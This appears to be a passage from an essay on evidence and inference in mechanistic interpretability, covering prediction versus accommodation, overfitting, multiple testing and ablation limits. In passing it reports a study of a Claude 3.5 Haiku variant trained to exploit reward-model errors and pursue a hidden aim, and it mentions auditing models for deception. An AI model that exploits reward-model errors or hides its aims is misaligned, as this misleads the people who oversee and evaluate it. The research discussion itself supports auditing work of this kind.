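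A finding about a model's internals isn't always a prediction, even if it came before anyone noticed the behaviour. Rumbelow and Watkins, for example, had no theory that ChatGPT's odd replies could confirm. Gurnee and colleagues had a reason to expect that "@@" would disrupt line breaks, so the dispute over whether predictions are better evidence applies directly to their result.

### Does the order matter in itself?

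According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes would mainly impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued that prediction only seems special because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it. That reason provides the extra support, so a hypothesis that was only a guess gains nothing from coming before the data.

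Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended predictivism with a thought experiment. An observer watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads the results back and adds that the next toss will be heads. A forecaster writes down 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out exactly as written. The people Maher asked gave the observer's last guess a probability of about 1/2 and the forecaster's a probability near 1, although the same 99 tosses support both. The probability of guessing 99 tosses by luck is

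(1/2)⁹⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰

so the forecaster almost certainly has some reliable method, however rare such methods are. The observer has given no sign of having one.

On this account, a successful prediction is evidence about the method behind it, and it counts for more when a guess would probably have failed. That gives a rough way to value the "@@" result. Six of the 180 comparison strings substantially disrupted the line break, so a string picked at random had about a 1 in 30 chance of doing so. Suppose that someone thought there was a 10% chance that studying attention heads reliably identifies disruptive strings. After one success, that should rise to

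0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/30) ≈ 77%

The 10% figure is arbitrary. The calculation is also generous, because someone who knew nothing about attention heads but guessed strings that look like code would probably have done better than 1 in 30.

Prediction adds little to the evidence when a pattern is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lange's version of the coin example, in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The observer and the forecaster then seem about equally likely to be right about the next toss. Similarly, it hardly matters that nobody predicted the grid of dots that Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6-plus-9 feature makes across 10,000 sums, because the grid is so regular.

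Maher also appeals to the history of chemistry. In 1871, Mendeleyev's table contained 62 known elements, and he described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until two of these were discovered. Two more elements added little to the evidence from the first 62, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions must have persuaded the chemists. Scerri and Worrall dispute that the timing played an important part.

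Worrall thinks the support a fact gives a theory depends on whether people needed the fact to build the theory, not on when they learned it. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands in an experiment. The bands then support that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave.

In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. They report that some of their swaps needed a stronger push than others before the output changed. Because they could adjust the strength, the fact that the output eventually changed is weak evidence. But the strength doesn't specify "Sacramento" as the new answer, and they didn't need that answer to build their account, so getting it is a proper test of that account.

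### Prediction as a guard against overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting, or fitting a theory to accidents in the data as well as to the real pattern. For example, a wavy enough curve can pass through every point on a graph and still be useless for predicting the next one.

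Their argument draws on a formula by Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the model. Suppose a model with three such values has a log probability of −40, and a model with ten has −36. The larger model fits better, but it scores −46 and the smaller one scores −43, so the smaller one should predict better.

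The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If they arrive at the same theory, or if an outsider can calculate both theories' scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If the outsider doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's correct predictions are evidence that she didn't overfit.

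Readers of interpretability research are often in the position of that outsider. They can see the final diagram, but nobody has a formula for counting the adjustable parts of an explanation based on features. Researchers choose which features to group, how broad to make each label and which parts of the graph to ignore. Nikankin and colleagues' list of arithmetic rules has a similar problem, because a long enough list would describe almost any neuron. Readers can't check how adjustable an explanation was, but a successful prediction partly makes up for that.

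Accommodation is harmless when the claim can't be adjusted to fit the data. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average exam score, which is calculated entirely from the scores but could hardly fit them if it were wrong. Some internal observations are nearly as direct. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit a reward model's errors. One feature related to those errors was active on all 100 short prompts that they laid out as a conversation, and on only one of the same prompts without that layout. This is convincing evidence of when the feature is active, though not of what it does, whether or not anyone predicted the result.

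Readers usually have only the researchers' word for whether the finding or the behaviour came first. *State of the field*, a 2013 review by Douglas and Magnus, discusses a scientist who presents data she already has as a prediction, and quotes Gardner's view that this would be dishonest in much the same way as fabricating results. That reaction makes most sense if a prediction provides more support for a theory than data the theory was built to fit. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dellsén argues that data of the second kind may be more trustworthy, because the scientist is less likely to have manipulated them to fit the theory.

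### How many stories did the researchers try?

Suppose that a researcher has 20 explanations of a model's behaviour, all of them false, and gives each a test that a false explanation passes 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one explanation passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a researcher tests 20 explanations and publishes only the one that passed, readers will see an impressive result and never learn about the other 19. Writing down every explanation before testing it doesn't fix this, but testing the one that passed again on new data would help. If a false explanation has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 0.25% chance of passing both, and the chance that any of 20 false explanations would pass both is about 5%.

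Kish described a real case of this kind in 1959. Researchers had compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. They found several strong correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a similar worry about neural networks. The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish when the researchers didn't correct for the number of places they had looked. The paper recommends running the same interpretability method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the method also finds a convincing "Texas" feature there, the original finding means little. Researchers can make the test stricter by randomising only some blocks or using a partly trained copy. The paper calls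 passing such a test a low bar.

Lindsey and colleagues published successes from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. That doesn't mean the successes were due to chance, because on the other prompts the researchers may have found no clear explanation to test, rather than testing a false one. It would be more useful to know how many clear explanations failed an intervention test, but we can't work that out from the share of prompts that gave insight.

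The researchers say they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study. If they kept to this, they didn't choose cases because the interventions worked, so the interventions were new tests. The cases are still a poor guide to the model as a whole, because they come from prompts where the method succeeds, and Haiku may use clear intermediate steps more often on those prompts than on others.

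### What do fixed labels and interventions establish?

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before the interventions, so they couldn't change a label to fit a result. For example, if suppressing the "Texas" group had made the model name a river, they couldn't have renamed the group "places near water" and counted the result as a success.

Fixing the labels doesn't undo earlier choices, such as which of several hundred nodes to put in a group. It also doesn't prevent later ones, such as reporting only the range of layers with the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

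Some results also follow from the method itself. When the researchers turn a feature down, they choose an intervention layer and hold the activations before it at fixed values. Suppose they choose layer 10, and the graph has an arrow from a feature in layer 3 to one in layer 7. Nothing else before layer 10 can react, so the layer-7 feature has to change as the arrow implies. Lindsey and colleagues call this sort of confirmation trivial.

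A feature in layer 15 could behave differently from the graph's prediction if influences that the graph leaves out outweigh the arrow, or if a chain of several arrows in the replacement model doesn't exist in the original model.

Suppressing a feature doesn't always change the model's final output, and when it does, the change can give a false idea of how important the feature is. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model with the hidden aim for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing features for the reward model's errors changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed stronger influences from ordinary cooking features, some of which promoted "chocolate" directly. The model had apparently learned a habit of recommending chocolate that barely depended on its wider aim. Removing a weak influence may be enough to change an answer if the model was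 almost as likely to give a different one.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drawing on research on zebra finches. When researchers temporarily silence one part of a finch's brain, the bird immediately stops singing properly. If they permanently destroy the same part, the bird has trouble singing for a while and then recovers. Temporary silencing apparently disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one, so it exaggerates how necessary that region is for song. Language models can also partly compensate for a missing attention head, and how much they compensate varies by input.

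### Should researchers study the behaviour first?

Neuroscientists have also disagreed about whether to study behaviour or the brain first. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should analyse an animal's behaviour carefully before they look for its causes in the brain. Otherwise they may collect a lot of data about neurons without knowing what they want the neurons to explain.

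In the same year, Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a microprocessor running old video games. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, much as interpretability researchers can with the parts of a network. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. No part of the chip is dedicated to a particular game, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to interpret the result that way. The methods found plenty of structure but did not explain how the processor works, which its engineers already understood.

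This result casts some doubt on the view that complete access to a neural network will eventually lead to understanding. It also suggests why ablation results need careful description. A head that a model needs to write rhymes might do something much more general, such as carrying information from one line to the next.

The best reply is that researchers who start from behaviour can investigate only what someone has already noticed or thought to ask about. Researchers who studied Haiku's couplets carefully, for example, might never have thought to look for a rhyme word at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells before they had any theory of them. They argue that such descriptive work has often come before conceptual breakthroughs in biology, and that an instrument is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible.

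This is a good reason to start with the mechanism, but researchers still need just as much evidence afterwards. Philosophers traditionally separate how someone discovers a hypothesis from how others should judge it. The same experiment would test an idea whether it came from an attention head, a dream or a customer complaint.

Krakauer's point is still relevant to designing that experiment. For example, the roles of Haiku's counting features became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues used texts with varying line widths.

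### When several mechanisms fit the same data

A well-designed experiment may still leave more than one explanation. For example, the XOR function is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, then return true if either check succeeds. The table shows the intermediate values, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

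| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the last column, so testing on natural inputs can't tell them apart. Testing with interventions looks more promising, because the methods have different intermediate steps.

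Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this on networks small enough for them to list every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms, and measured

interchange accuracy = share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output

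Both algorithms had a perfect score of 1, each in several places in the network. The researchers also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting them. Many parts could compute XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

The result shows that even a perfect score on an intervention test may not identify a single mechanism. It doesn't show how common this problem is in real language models, which are far larger and handle many more inputs than the four in the table. More inputs rule out more explanations, but a larger network also allows more of them.

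A successful prediction doesn't solve this problem if the rival explanation makes the same prediction. Leplin, a philosopher who defends the special value of prediction, therefore says that a success supports a theory's truth only if no alternative available at the time gave a good reason to expect the same result. The "@@" result may not meet this condition, because the string might instead make the model expect a different kind of document. Critics object to "at the time", because a rival proposed later weakens the support for the theory just as much.

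Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets them control it. That standard would suit an engineer who wants to prevent bad line breaks, but not an auditor who wants to know whether a model meant to deceive someone, because rival explanations could lead to opposite answers.

### Does a successful forecast show that the mechanism is real?

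Realists in the philosophy of science think that successful theories describe things that really exist, such as quarks. Instrumentalists think that science aims to predict what people can observe, and that a theory can do this without being true. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view of their bracket models, where some attention heads can be used to predict which rule a model follows, though those heads may not help to apply it.

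The main argument for scientific realism is that science's success would otherwise be a miracle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument's defenders rely particularly on new predictions, since it is no surprise that a theory fits the facts it was built to fit. Opponents reply that many successful theories, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, later turned out to be false.

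Some realists respond by believing only the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions. This is a sensible way to read the "@@" result. To make their prediction, Gurnee and colleagues needed to know that certain heads help to track the length of a line and that "@@" draws those heads' attention, but not that the count lies on a twisting curve in six dimensions. The prediction's success therefore supports the claims about the heads much more than the claim about the curve, which depends on separate evidence.

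An instrumentalist can accept the same forecast but claim only that attention to "@@" is a useful warning sign. If researchers stopped the heads from attending to "@@", only a realist about the heads would have a particular reason to expect the newline to come back.

A forecast can also succeed without a miracle if it relies on a side effect of training, as it may in some of the bracket models. Realism about a particular head therefore requires both successful forecasts and evidence that the head does what the explanation claims.

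### Proposed standards of inference

Several recent proposals try to make such claims easier to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task, and the other compares methods for finding a particular variable in a model's activations. A shared test makes it harder for researchers to choose only the examples on which a new method works. But the tasks are chosen in advance, so a high score doesn't show that a method would reveal a behaviour nobody had noticed.

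Hu and colleagues focus more on what researchers can claim from each kind of evidence. Showing that a model contains a line count, or even that it uses one, doesn't establish what a particular head does with the count. To establish that, researchers need an experiment whose result would differ if the head did something else. They then have to work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the choice to study neurons, features or whole circuits as a hypothesis, because a method can find neat results at one level when the computation is organised at another.

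Experiments on mice preparing to move illustrate the difficulty of testing whether a behaviour depends on a particular component. Silencing one side of a brain region disrupted activity there, but the activity soon recovered. When researchers silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the mouse had to respond. Apparently, either side could keep the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. Likewise, if ablating a component seems to have no effect on a language model, a second component may hold the same information.

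Biderman and colleagues want theories that predict what a model will do before training has finished, or even begun. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 cm long and predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue must exist in Madagascar. Other people found the moth more than four decades later.

Biderman and colleagues also object that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. A model trained from a different random start may lack the same components, and sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features from the same model. But Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that the method a circuit uses stays fairly consistent across training and model size, even when its components change. A prediction about which inputs will break the method may therefore hold for more models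 than a prediction about what a particular attention head will do.
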